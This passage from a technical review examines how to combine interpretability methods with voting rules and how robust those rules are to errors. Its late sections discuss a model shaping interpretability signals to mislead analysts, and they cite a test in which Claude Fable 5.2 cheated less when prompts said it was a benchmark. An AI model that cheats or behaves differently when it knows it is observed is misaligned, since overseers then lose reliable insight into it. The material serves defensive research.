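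- *Behaviour*, Q(S), is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. On a task about years, it is instead the share of valid answers.

Both measures require replacing the signals outside the circuit. For F, the researchers tried activations from other prompts (resampling), average activations and zeros. For Q, they always used resampling. They counted a *misranking* when one circuit had higher Q and the other had higher F. They compared only circuits of the same size, so neither could score higher by keeping more of the model.

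In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four language tasks and swapped some of their components for others, without using a discovery method. With resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits. On the task where GPT-2 has to complete a span of years with a year later than the first, switching F from resampling to zeros raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits that F wrongly favoured were 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

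The second experiment compared circuits from four discovery methods on the same tasks.

| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in Q | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| Automatic circuit discovery | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Learned edge selection | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

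The resampling rates look worse than they are. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so a gap of one point represents three answers out of 300. Some of the circuits they count as worse may have scored lower only because of which prompts were used in the test. F can distinguish a good circuit from a very bad one, but it is unreliable for choosing between two good ones, the choice on which methods are most likely to conflict.

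Using several scores does not solve the problem. The researchers also scored circuits by two measures of how strongly the circuits favoured correct answers over wrong ones. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). The scores use the same replaced signals, so this is another example of closely related voters making the same mistake.

The figures for zeros need to be read differently, because Q itself depends on an intervention. A rate of 53.4% means that zeroing and resampling disagree more than half the time about which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues count these disagreements against zeroing because their standard uses resampling, but someone who defined good behaviour by zeroing, as Chen and colleagues do, would count them against resampling. Every measurement requires this choice, because a circuit can't run without something in place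 of its missing inputs.

A high Q also does not show that a circuit is the right mechanism. Geng and colleagues used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose creators plant a known mechanism in each model. On nine of the ten, circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients had a higher average Q than the planted mechanism, and on the tenth they tied. On one model, the averages were 100% for the discovered circuits and 97.8% for the planted mechanism, so an analyst who chose by behaviour alone would reject the planted mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism.

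They attribute many of the misrankings to *context distortion*. Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it, and this may affect one circuit more than another. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misrankings that also occurred on new prompts and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model. They made up to 50 attempts per misranking, each with a random group of connections covering 5% to 80% of those available. An attempt counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones.

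Restoring replaced signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases it worked at the 5% level, where the median restoration covered only 17 connections. This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but it does not give analysts a way to correct rankings, because the researchers already knew which circuit had the higher Q and searched for restorations that favoured it. A similar search might also reverse correct rankings. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

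### Explanations of random networks

All of these comparisons assume that the network has learned a mechanism. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from earlier studies, which had obtained plausible attribution maps, sparse autoencoder features and circuits from neural networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, a probe on an untrained language model predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

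The probe's result may be correct, because random weights can preserve information about which words a sentence contains, and those words are evidence of its sentiment. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to detect sentiment.

Voting cannot correct this mistake, because a rule such as Borda's or Kemeny's returns a ranking for any set of ballots, including ballots about a random network. Methods might agree about a random network if they all respond to its architecture or to the same features of the input. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. An analyst using a panel of methods could measure how strongly their ballots agree on the real network and on 20 randomised ones. If the real network had no more structure than the randomised ones, it would show the strongest agreement of all 21 only about 5% of the time.

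Passing this check would show that there is something to explain, but not that there is only one explanation. The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. Attribution and probing results may contain too little information to single one out, and limiting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with this. Circuits may be ambiguous because several pathways can each produce the behaviour, in which case it helps to test them with more kinds of intervention. If several explanations still pass, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

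### What an average of two circuits describes

Suppose two methods return the two Mary-and-John circuits, and an analyst averages them by giving each edge 1 point if a circuit contains it and 0 if not. The 96 shared edges average 1, another 2,255 average one half, and about 30,000 average 0. To build a circuit of 1,200 edges, the analyst would take the shared edges and choose 1,104 of the 2,255 tied ones. The result would contain roughly half of each circuit, and it may not work even though both originals had perfect accuracy. An average of one half shows only that one of the two searches selected the edge, and doesn't measure how much the edge contributes.

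The average is more useful when the circuits are different samples of one mechanism, as in the copying task. It then measures how reliably the search selects each edge, and the edges that most runs select can form a good circuit. If the circuits apply to different prompts, the average describes the dataset as much as the model. With nine addition problems for every question about boxes, the addition mechanism would get nine times the weight, even though the mix of prompts doesn't change how the model answers each one.

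Two circuits that cover different prompts, two rival circuits, and two samples of one mechanism can all produce the same average, so the analyst has to examine the original circuits to tell these cases apart. One test is to run each circuit on the prompts that produced the other. If either fails, the circuits may cover different prompts, and the analyst should not average them. If both succeed, they may be rivals or samples of one mechanism, and the analyst still has to test the combined circuit.

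## Experiments that combine several methods

Combined explanations must pass the same tests as single ones, and several research groups have run these tests. The most demanding test compares the combination with the best single method. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that an average does no worse than a method picked at random, which is little help to an analyst who already has a good method.

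### Ten attribution methods on images

Xu and colleagues combined ten attribution methods on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The images came from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and from three medical datasets. They ranked patches of 14 by 14 pixels, masked the top 20 with an average colour and ran the classifier again. If the top-ranked patches are the ones that matter, masking them should make the classifier perform much worse.

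The paper measures the damage in two ways, fidelity and consistency. It defines fidelity as the loss of accuracy and consistency as the share of predictions that change. But it marks lower scores as better, which makes sense only if fidelity is the accuracy that remains and consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, first with all ten methods and then with only the methods that passed a filter.

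| Rule | Fidelity, all ten | Fidelity, filtered | Consistency, all ten | Consistency, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | | 0.34 | |
| Averaging | 0.37 | not tested | 0.45 | not tested |
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

With all ten methods, no rule beat the best single method on either measure. With the filter, all four voting rules beat it on fidelity, but none did on consistency, where Kemeny's rule did slightly worse than it had without the filter. The paper doesn't state whether the best single method is the same for both measures. If the researchers chose it separately for each, it is harder to beat than any one method would be.

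The filtered rules did better on DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images. They scored 0.48 to 0.49 on fidelity, against 0.52 for the best single method, and 0.54 to 0.57 on consistency, against 0.59. But when the researchers added salt-and-pepper noise to these images, the filtered rules' fidelity changed two to three times as much as the best single method's. The paper's conclusion that filtered voting gives reliable improvements is therefore too strong, although fidelity improved on both datasets.

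### What the filter selects

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to the noise model described earlier. The noise model depends on distances from the true ranking, which is unknown, so the filter uses the combined ranking instead. For every image, it combines the rankings from the top *n* methods and measures how far each method's ranking is from the combined one. A statistical test then compares those distances with the distribution the noise model predicts. The filter keeps the smallest *n* that passes the test.

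This procedure checks agreement, not accuracy, so it would miss a mistake that the selected methods share.

The test may not measure whether ballots fit the noise model. As the paper describes it, the test seems to compare the distances with an exponential distribution. Under the noise model, the probability of any one ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the truth, but the number of rankings at each distance rises steeply at first. With 20 patches, one ranking matches the truth and 19 are one swap of neighbours away. If each swap makes a ranking two thirds as likely, a distance of one is 19 × 2/3 ≈ 13 times as common as a distance of zero. Ballots that followed the noise model perfectly would therefore fail a test for exponential distances.

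A simpler explanation is that the filter keeps good methods and drops bad ones. Suppose ten methods make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for three of them and 16 for the other seven. Averaging all ten gives an error variance of (3 × 1 + 7 × 16)/100 = 1.15, which is slightly worse than any of the three good methods alone. Averaging only the good ones gives 3/9 ≈ 0.33. This matches the pattern in the fidelity results without a voting rule or noise model.

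The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the researchers never applied the filter to plain averaging. If averaging the selected methods also scored about 0.31, the selection would explain most of the gain. They could also compare sets of equally good methods that pass the test with sets that fail it. They state that the combined explanation starts to beat the best method exactly when the test is passed, but the published table shows only the results with and without the filter. It also omits the values of *n* and the criterion for counting a method as "top".

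In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model on a separate part of the data to make the explanations more independent. The results did not differ meaningfully from those obtained by training every model on the same data. This suggests that sharing a model or its training data was not the main problem, but it doesn't rule out correlated errors, because retraining doesn't remove a method's own bias.

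### Fitting the weights to a quality score

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) showed how to select methods without a noise model. They take a weighted average of the methods' scores, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and set the weights separately for each prediction so that the average does as well as possible on a chosen quality measure.

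The approach works for any measure of the form

Q(φ) = E‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²,

where φ is the list of attribution scores, γ₁ picks out some information from it, and γ₂ is what that information should be. For example, γ₁ could add up the scores of some randomly perturbed pixels, and γ₂ could be the resulting change in the model's output. The average of the squared difference is called infidelity, and lower is better. With a different choice of γ₁ and γ₂, the same formula measures how much an explanation changes when someone adds a little noise to the image.

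Decker and colleagues prove that, for weights wᵢ and a combined explanation φ*,

Q(φ*) = Σ wᵢ Q(φᵢ) − Σ wᵢ E‖γ₁(φᵢ − φ*)‖².

The first term is the methods' average squared error, and the second measures how much the methods differ from the combined explanation. Combining methods therefore helps more when they disagree, and not at all if they always agree. In the earlier example, a head's true score is 0.5 and three methods report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their squared errors average 0.107 and their squared distances from their mean average 0.036, so the mean's squared error is 0.071. Optimised weights would eliminate this error by putting all the weight on the first method, which has no error.

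The researchers fitted the weights for each image using 50 random perturbations and tested them on 200 new perturbations. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, averaged over 500 ImageNet images. The two columns use partly different sets of seven methods.

| Explanation | Change under noise | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 | 2.916 |
| Plain average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights fitted to reduce change under noise | 0.410 | 2.956 |
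| Weights fitted to reduce infidelity | 0.471 | 2.595 |
| Weights fitted to both | 0.427 | 2.729 |

As in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the plain average didn't beat the best single method, but a more selective combination did. This makes it more plausible that selection explains the gains from the filter. The best weights varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so dropping the same methods for every image would lose some of the benefit.

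The combined explanation can only be as good as the measure used to fit its weights. An explanation that was identical for every image would never change under noise, but it would be useless. The weights fitted to reduce change under noise also gave slightly worse infidelity than the plain average. Infidelity, like faithfulness scores for circuits, depends on the choice of perturbation. The researchers partly checked for this by fitting the weights with blurred pixels and testing them with pixels set to zero or to the average colour, and the fitted weights still beat every individual method.

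Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods will also affect the combination. They left voting rules to future work.

### Weighting methods by several criteria

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combined weights with voting. They explained the predictions of random forests (models that average many decision trees) on three credit datasets and two health datasets. The voters were LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor finds a simple rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and they converted its rules into feature scores.

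They rated each explanation on complexity, faithfulness and stability, and turned the ratings into weights with a method called TOPSIS. TOPSIS compares each explanation with an imaginary one that has the best rating on every criterion and another that has the worst. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the distances to these two, the weight is

S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻).

An explanation that is worst on all three criteria therefore gets no vote.

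The best-performing rule gives a feature 1/rank² points from each method, multiplied by the method's weight. This is a positional rule that strongly favours first places, although Chatterjee and colleagues call it a weighted sum. With equal weights, A would win on the five ballots used earlier, with 3.22 points to B's 2.75 and C's 0.83, whereas Borda's rule picks B.

Chatterjee and colleagues report that the weighted sum consistently did better than a weighted version of pairwise majority voting. They compared the rules on only five predictions from each dataset. For each prediction, they ranked the combined explanation against the three single ones, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table gives the combined explanation's average rank across the five datasets.

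| Criterion | Weighted sum | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Faithfulness | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Stability | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Nearly all of the difference is in complexity, which the paper measures as

(Σ 1/Rᵢ) × log(d + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × s),

where Rᵢ is the rank of feature *i*, d is the number of features and s is the standard deviation of the ranks. Any ranking without ties uses each place from 1 to d exactly once, so all such rankings get the same score. The measure can therefore distinguish explanations only by their ties. On faithfulness and stability, the two rules were about equally good.

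The combined explanation was also not clearly more faithful than the single ones. The researchers tested it on all five datasets with two ways of calculating the weights, and it was significantly more faithful than any other method in only one of those ten tests. On one credit dataset, it was worst or joint worst on faithfulness with both weightings, although the researchers mainly wanted to avoid the worst score on any criterion. The tests used only about ten predictions per dataset, so they could easily have missed real differences.

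SHAP was more stable than the combined explanation on every dataset. This fits an assumption in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that a combination can't be more robust than its most robust member. The ResNet-18 results above show that this assumption doesn't always hold. The best fitted average changed less under noise than any single method did, because averaging can cancel out unrelated fluctuations.

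### Averaging circuit scores

For circuits, the main evidence comes from a 2025 competition based on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf and colleagues combined methods on three pairings of model and task: GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 on the Mary-and-John task, and Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

Three of the methods, including the two refined versions mentioned earlier, were variants of edge attribution patching, so the researchers could reasonably treat their scores as comparable. The fourth method, edge pruning, learns how much of each edge's signal to keep while training the circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour. It is more precise than the other three but slower, so the researchers initialised it with the scores from one of them.

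The competition's performance ratio averages the faithfulness measure f over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. The table shows the results on the private test, whose prompts the teams couldn't see.

| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen, Mary and John | Qwen, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single baseline | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three related methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
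| Edge pruning with a head start | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three related methods gave no overall gain, but adding a fourth, edge pruning, raised the average by 0.24. Most of this gain did not come from variety among the voters, because edge pruning scored 1.75 without any averaging, which accounts for about two thirds of it. The researchers had also tuned edge pruning on validation data using the competition's own two measures. The remaining 0.08 or so is the evidence that averaging edge pruning with the other methods helps.

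The fourth method is also not fully independent of the other three. It starts from the scores of one of them, and in both Qwen experiments it took the signs of its scores from that method, because the pruning procedure produces only positive scores.

Scores for the three related methods differ widely between tasks, which the overall result doesn't show. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists their individual scores, which appear to come from a public test. On Qwen's Mary-and-John task, the simplest variant scored 0.26 and the two refined versions each scored 1.63, while the average of all three scored 1.83 on the public test. The average also beat each of the three methods on GPT-2, but on multiple choice it scored 0.99, below the best single method's 1.16. The multiple-choice data contained only 110 training prompts and 50 test prompts, so both the edge scores and the results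 are less certain for that task. The researchers also couldn't exactly reproduce the published baselines on the public test, so small differences from those baselines mean little.

A circuit can have a high performance ratio without matching the model well. The full model would score 1, so 2.43 means that the circuits favored the right name much more strongly than the model does, because they leave out components that work against the right answer. The competition's other measure is more relevant to an analyst who wants to know how the model behaves, because it records how far a circuit's preference for the right name is from the model's. On that measure, the baseline and the average of all four methods both scored 0.03. Combining methods therefore produced circuits that did the task better but didn't match the model more closely.

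Nikankin and colleagues achieved the competition's strongest results on the second measure with a different approach. They resampled the training prompts, recalculated the edge scores and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. This approach combines repeated runs of one method, so it reduces only random error. It did much worse than a standard baseline on the task where Llama-3.1 answered the multiple-choice questions, with a distance of 0.45 against the baseline's 0.14. The organisers concluded that there was no clear winner.

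### Unions and intersections of circuits

Mondorf and colleagues also tried taking each edge's highest or lowest score instead of the mean. The highest score works like a union, since an edge needs support from only one method, and the lowest works like an intersection. The mean gave the best results, but the paper doesn't report scores for the other two.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why neither a union nor an intersection is likely to be ideal. They compare two ways to test an edge. *Noising* is the patching described earlier, which replaces the edge's normal signal with one from an altered sentence. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered sentence and restores the edge's normal signal.

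Noising and denoising can find different edges. If a component needs signals from two edges at once (an AND gate), replacing either signal stops it working, so noising finds both edges. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one signal isn't enough to make the component work again. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both edges and noising finds neither. When the signals add together, both tests find both edges.

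| How two edges combine | Found by noising | Found by denoising | In the intersection | In the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | both | neither | neither | both |
| Either is enough | neither | both | neither | both |
| Effects add up | both | both | both | both |

The intersection therefore loses every edge that works only in combination with another and every edge that has a backup. But a circuit needs both edges of an AND gate and at least one edge of an OR gate to reproduce the behaviour. The union contains enough edges, but some are redundant. The disagreement is useful here because it shows how the edges work together, which a single combined score would hide.

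The researchers checked this classification on GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task by removing one or two edges that led to the same component. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR edges, removing one did little damage. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. This is good evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the classification works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If one circuit has far more edges than the other, many additive edges will appear in only one of them and be misclassified as AND or OR.

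They also ran searches that used both tests at once, and compared the resulting circuits with circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Removing the circuits found with both tests did more damage to the model, which suggests that they included more of the backups. The researchers acknowledge that these circuits weren't noticeably more faithful when run on their own. Their theory predicts this, because a circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to do the task.

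Intersections can work better when the voters are different settings of one method. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) built one attribution graph for each prompt and pruned it with nine combinations of thresholds. The consensus circuit contained only the edges that survived all nine. The thresholds had to vary in opposite directions, because otherwise each circuit would contain the next and their intersection would be the smallest one. This happened on all 70 prompts when Parekh tried three nested settings.

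The main measure was the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit retained. On Gemma-2-2B, the consensus beat a same-size selection of the union's most influential edges on 47 of 50 prompts, but it beat a random selection from the union on only 37. The best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of the 50, and on 14 of 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, though only by small margins. Parekh argues that an analyst couldn't know the best setting in advance, but an analyst who cared only about retained weight could try all nine and keep the best, because this measure can be calculated directly from the graph.

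A second test, which copied activations from one prompt to another, supports the consensus more strongly. Copying the activations of the consensus components moved the output towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random components and 1.6 for components matched for influence. The consensus therefore contained components that affect the output, at least on short factual questions.

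Strict intersections did much worse in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where the voters were circuits found for different sets of words. The edges common to all five sets kept a share of accuracy that fell steadily with model size, from 71% to the 14% mentioned earlier. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so separate searches are less likely to pick the same ones. Majority voting helped, both under the three-out-of-five rule described earlier and across repeated runs on the same kind of words, where it raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

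An intersection of different methods would probably lose even more. In the largest of these models, automatic circuit discovery and a gradient-based method found circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.28, meaning that about 44% of each circuit's edges were shared. At that size, the gradient-based circuit reproduced the behaviour with an accuracy of only 2 to 5%, compared with 86 to 88% for the other circuit, so giving the two methods equal votes would be a mistake here.

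### Combining all three families

These experiments combine either several attribution methods or several circuit methods, and none includes a probe. There may be no published experiment that pools attribution, probing and circuit ballots into one ranking.

Recent guides to interpretability recommend using different families of methods for different jobs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, rates probing as weak evidence about causes and circuit discovery as strong evidence. It treats attribution rankings as proposals that researchers should check by intervening on the model. *Mechanist* uses SHAP for evidence about the input, to complement methods that examine the model's internal mechanism. In both cases, researchers use one method's result as input or a supplement to another's, and they don't have to decide how many votes each method should get.

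Pooling all three would also raise practical problems that appear even within one family. Mondorf and colleagues considered adding the method information flow routes, in which the scores of the edges leading into a component sum to 1. To compare it with the other methods, they had to rescale those methods' scores in the same way. Information flow routes did clearly worse than the baseline, and they left it out of the final combination. A probe's accuracy would be even harder to convert, because it isn't a score for an edge.

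The ten InterpBench models with planted mechanisms would be a good place to start, because researchers could compare each combined ranking with the planted mechanism instead of a faithfulness score. The probe's ballot could come from amnesic probing, so that all three ballots concerned the same question. Researchers would also have to avoid choosing the best single method with hindsight, for example by choosing it, along with any weights or filters, on five of the models and testing everything on the other five.

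## When the model under study can influence the methods

Choosing better methods only helps up to a point, because every method relies on data the model produces. The errors discussed so far were accidents, such as sampling noise or a bias in one technique. But a model can also make a ballot wrong by producing misleading signals, either because someone built it to or because it learned to during training. Accidents are as likely to affect unimportant comparisons as important ones, whereas a deliberate alteration can target the comparison that matters most to the analyst.

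### Strategic voters and bribed voters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers voting rules that pick a single winner from any profile of rankings. If at least three candidates can win, every such rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among those candidates always wins, or is open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in some profile, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

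Suppose three voters rank four candidates A B C D, two others rank them B A C D, and they use Borda's rule to pick the winner. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the voters who prefer B submits B C D A instead, A drops to 11 points and B wins with 12.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to interpretability, because the methods have no preferences about the result. Integrated Gradients, for example, returns the same scores whatever the voting rule. The model might act strategically, but it doesn't vote and could only affect the result by influencing the methods' outputs. Making one method a dictator, so that its output alone decides the result, would remove any reason for voters to misreport their preferences, but it would also mean that the model could control the result by altering that one output.

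Rules that discourage lying can be less accurate. Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, studied voters who all want the group to find the truth but will misreport if that makes the right answer more likely. Xia looked for rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that never reward misreporting under a broad class of noise models. The only such rules are lotteries that choose between a random voter's answer and a completely random answer. A randomly chosen voter is right only as often as the average voter, however many people vote. Interpretability methods don't misreport strategically, so an analyst who used such a lottery would lose the benefit of combining them without needing the protection.

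Bribery, in which an outsider changes some ballots to make a chosen candidate win, is a closer match. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* examines how hard it is to calculate whether a given amount of bribery is enough. The difficulty depends strongly on the setting. For weighted voters under positional rules, including Borda's, the problem is easy in some cases and NP-complete in others. Even NP-completeness offers little protection, because a problem that is hard in general can still have easy instances.

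Unlike a briber, who can usually dictate each bought ballot separately, a model can affect a ballot only through its own computation, which still has to produce its normal outputs. But a single change to that computation may alter many ballots at once.

### One altered ballot among ten

Suppose ten methods rank eleven components, A to K. Nine of them rank the components in alphabetical order. The tenth ranking, which the model has influenced, puts B first and A last and leaves the others in the same order. Borda's rule gives 10 points for first place and none for last.

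| Component | Points from nine ballots | Points from the altered ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 9 × 9 = 81 | 10 | 91 |
| C | 9 × 8 = 72 | 9 | 81 |

B wins, although nine of the ten methods rank A above it. With a random ballot in place of the altered one, B would win only if that ballot ranked B first and A last, which has a 1 in 110 chance.

With m components and n methods, k ballots altered in this way put B ahead of A if

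k(m − 1) > n − k, or k/n > 1/m.

Borda's rule is therefore easier to mislead when the list is long. With 144 heads, one altered ballot can outweigh up to 142 others. The rule is harder to mislead when the unaltered ballots place A and B further apart. If they ranked B sixth instead of second, four of the ten ballots would have to be altered to lift B above A.

Kemeny's rule keeps A first, because A still beats every other component by nine ballots to one. The ranking A B C … K has 10 disagreements with the ballots, compared with 18 for B A C … K.

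Averages of scores have the same weakness as Borda's rule. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and nine methods score A at 0.9 and B at 0.8. If the tenth scores A at 0 and B at 1, the means are 0.81 and 0.82, so B overtakes A, but the medians stay at 0.9 and 0.8. Without limits on the scores, one altered method could move the mean to any value. If fewer than half of the scores are false, they can move the median only within the range of the genuine scores.

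| Rule | Altered methods out of ten needed to put B ahead of A |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 |
| Borda | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | 2 |
| Median score or median rank | 5 |
| Kemeny | 6 (5 give a tie) |

The veto rule, which reports only unanimous comparisons, would still rank B to K correctly. But it would leave out A, the most important component, because one altered ballot is enough to break unanimity on all ten comparisons that involve A. The rule never reports a false comparison as long as at least one ballot is correct.

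The median and Kemeny's rule do well here because the other methods agree completely. The methods disagree in the five ballots used earlier, where three rank A B C and two rank B C A. Changing one A B C ballot to B A C gives B a majority over A, and Kemeny's ranking changes from A B C to B A C. If A leads B by w ballots, switching just over w/2 ballots from A over B to B over A reverses the majority.

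*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) measures this fragility with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest change in the distribution of ballots that moves the result by a given distance. In one example, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs in Kemeny's ranking. A small change can reverse the whole result when the ballots are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings, but it takes a large change when nearly all the ballots are identical. Five percent is less than one ballot in a panel of ten, so an analyst should check how much the result changes if any single ballot is false.

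*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) reports that Kemeny's rule was still the most robust in simulations, both when some ballots were completely random and when some came from a distribution centred on the reverse of the true ranking. Copeland's rule, which ranks components by how many others they beat, came second. Applying the neighbour swaps described earlier to Borda's result consistently recovered Kemeny's ranking. In the eleven-component example, swapping A and B is enough.

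### Limits on the damage from any errors

The Mallows model assumes that errors are random and independent, so it is a poor guide to deliberate alterations. *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2015) assumes only that, on average, the ballots disagree with the true ranking on at most t pairs, so the errors can follow any pattern within that limit, including the most damaging one.

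Under this assumption, Kemeny's ranking is wrong about at most 2t pairs. Write d for the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree. For every ballot,

d(truth, Kemeny) ≤ d(truth, ballot) + d(ballot, Kemeny).

Averaged over the ballots, the first term on the right is at most t by assumption. The second is also at most t, because no ranking is closer to the ballots on average than Kemeny's, and the true ranking's average distance is at most t. The analyst doesn't need to know t to use the rule, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of ballots.

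More ballots don't improve the guarantee, because the incorrect ballots may all contain the same error. If half the ballots are correct and the other half swap the top two components, t is one half, and nothing in the ballots indicates which half is correct. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of values of t, no rule can guarantee much better than 2t. This also holds for three other measures of the distance between rankings.

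Suppose the nine matching ballots in the eleven-component example are correct. The altered ballot has 10 wrong pairs, so t is 1 and Kemeny's ranking can have at most two wrong pairs out of 55, though it actually has none. Borda's ranking has one, which is also within the limit, but that pair decides which component comes first. Limiting the number of wrong pairs is therefore of little use to an analyst who only wants the top component.

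The limit also becomes loose quickly. With 144 heads and ten ballots, one completely reversed and the rest correct, the limit is 2,059 wrong pairs out of 10,296. With three reversed ballots it is 6,177, while a random ranking averages only 5,148. Kemeny's ranking would be perfect in both cases because most of the ballots are correct. The limit is loose because it must also cover panels where every ballot contains errors.

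Procaccia and colleagues also designed a rule that uses an estimate of t. It lists every ranking whose average distance from the ballots is at most that estimate, then picks the ranking whose greatest distance from any listed ranking is smallest. They tested it on profiles of about 20 ballots from online workers, who ordered four images by number of dots or four puzzle positions by distance from the solution. The rule was more accurate than Borda's, Kemeny's and several others when the estimate of t was correct or moderately too high, but not reliably so when it was too low. The workers made honest mistakes about four items, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule would handle deliberate alterations to long lists of components.

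### When most methods read the same signal

Every guarantee above weakens as the number of altered ballots grows, and a model could alter several at once. Six gradient-based methods all use the same gradients, so one change to the gradients could affect all six ballots, whereas a briber would have to buy each vote separately. This overlap can also cause methods to share accidental errors, but a model could exploit it deliberately.

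Suppose six of ten methods put B first and A last, the other four put A first and B last, and all ten agree on everything else. A rule that gives every method equal weight and treats all components alike can distinguish the two groups only by their size. Whichever group it follows, it is wrong if that group's ballots are the altered ones, so no such rule can give the right result both when the four are altered and when the six are. If the methods split five to five, the rule has to rank A and B equally.

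As with copied votes, the analyst has to know which methods read the same signal. If the six methods count as one vote, A wins by four votes to one. Grouping them helps only if the alteration doesn't also affect the other four. If all ten methods read the same altered signal, they may all agree on the wrong answer, and no set of weights can correct it.

Nearly all methods share one input, the prompts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative test that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% without the line to 53% with it.

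An analyst who used prompts with that line to look for the cause of cheating would mostly be studying runs without cheating. Attribution, probing and circuit methods could all describe those runs correctly and still be wrong about the model in ordinary use. The test measured behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model misled any interpretability method. But it is a reason to repeat an analysis on prompts that don't look like a test, because a voting rule can't reveal behaviour that never occurred in the runs the methods analysed.

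### Classifiers built to hide a bias

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, combined abductive explanations of classifiers that other researchers had built to hide a bias from LIME and SHAP. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.

One decision can have several such explanations. In the paper's example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets every condition, the explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}.

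The paper compares three ways to turn these sets into scores.

| Rule | Score for a feature | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | number of explanations that contain it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | the same, with each explanation divided by its size | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

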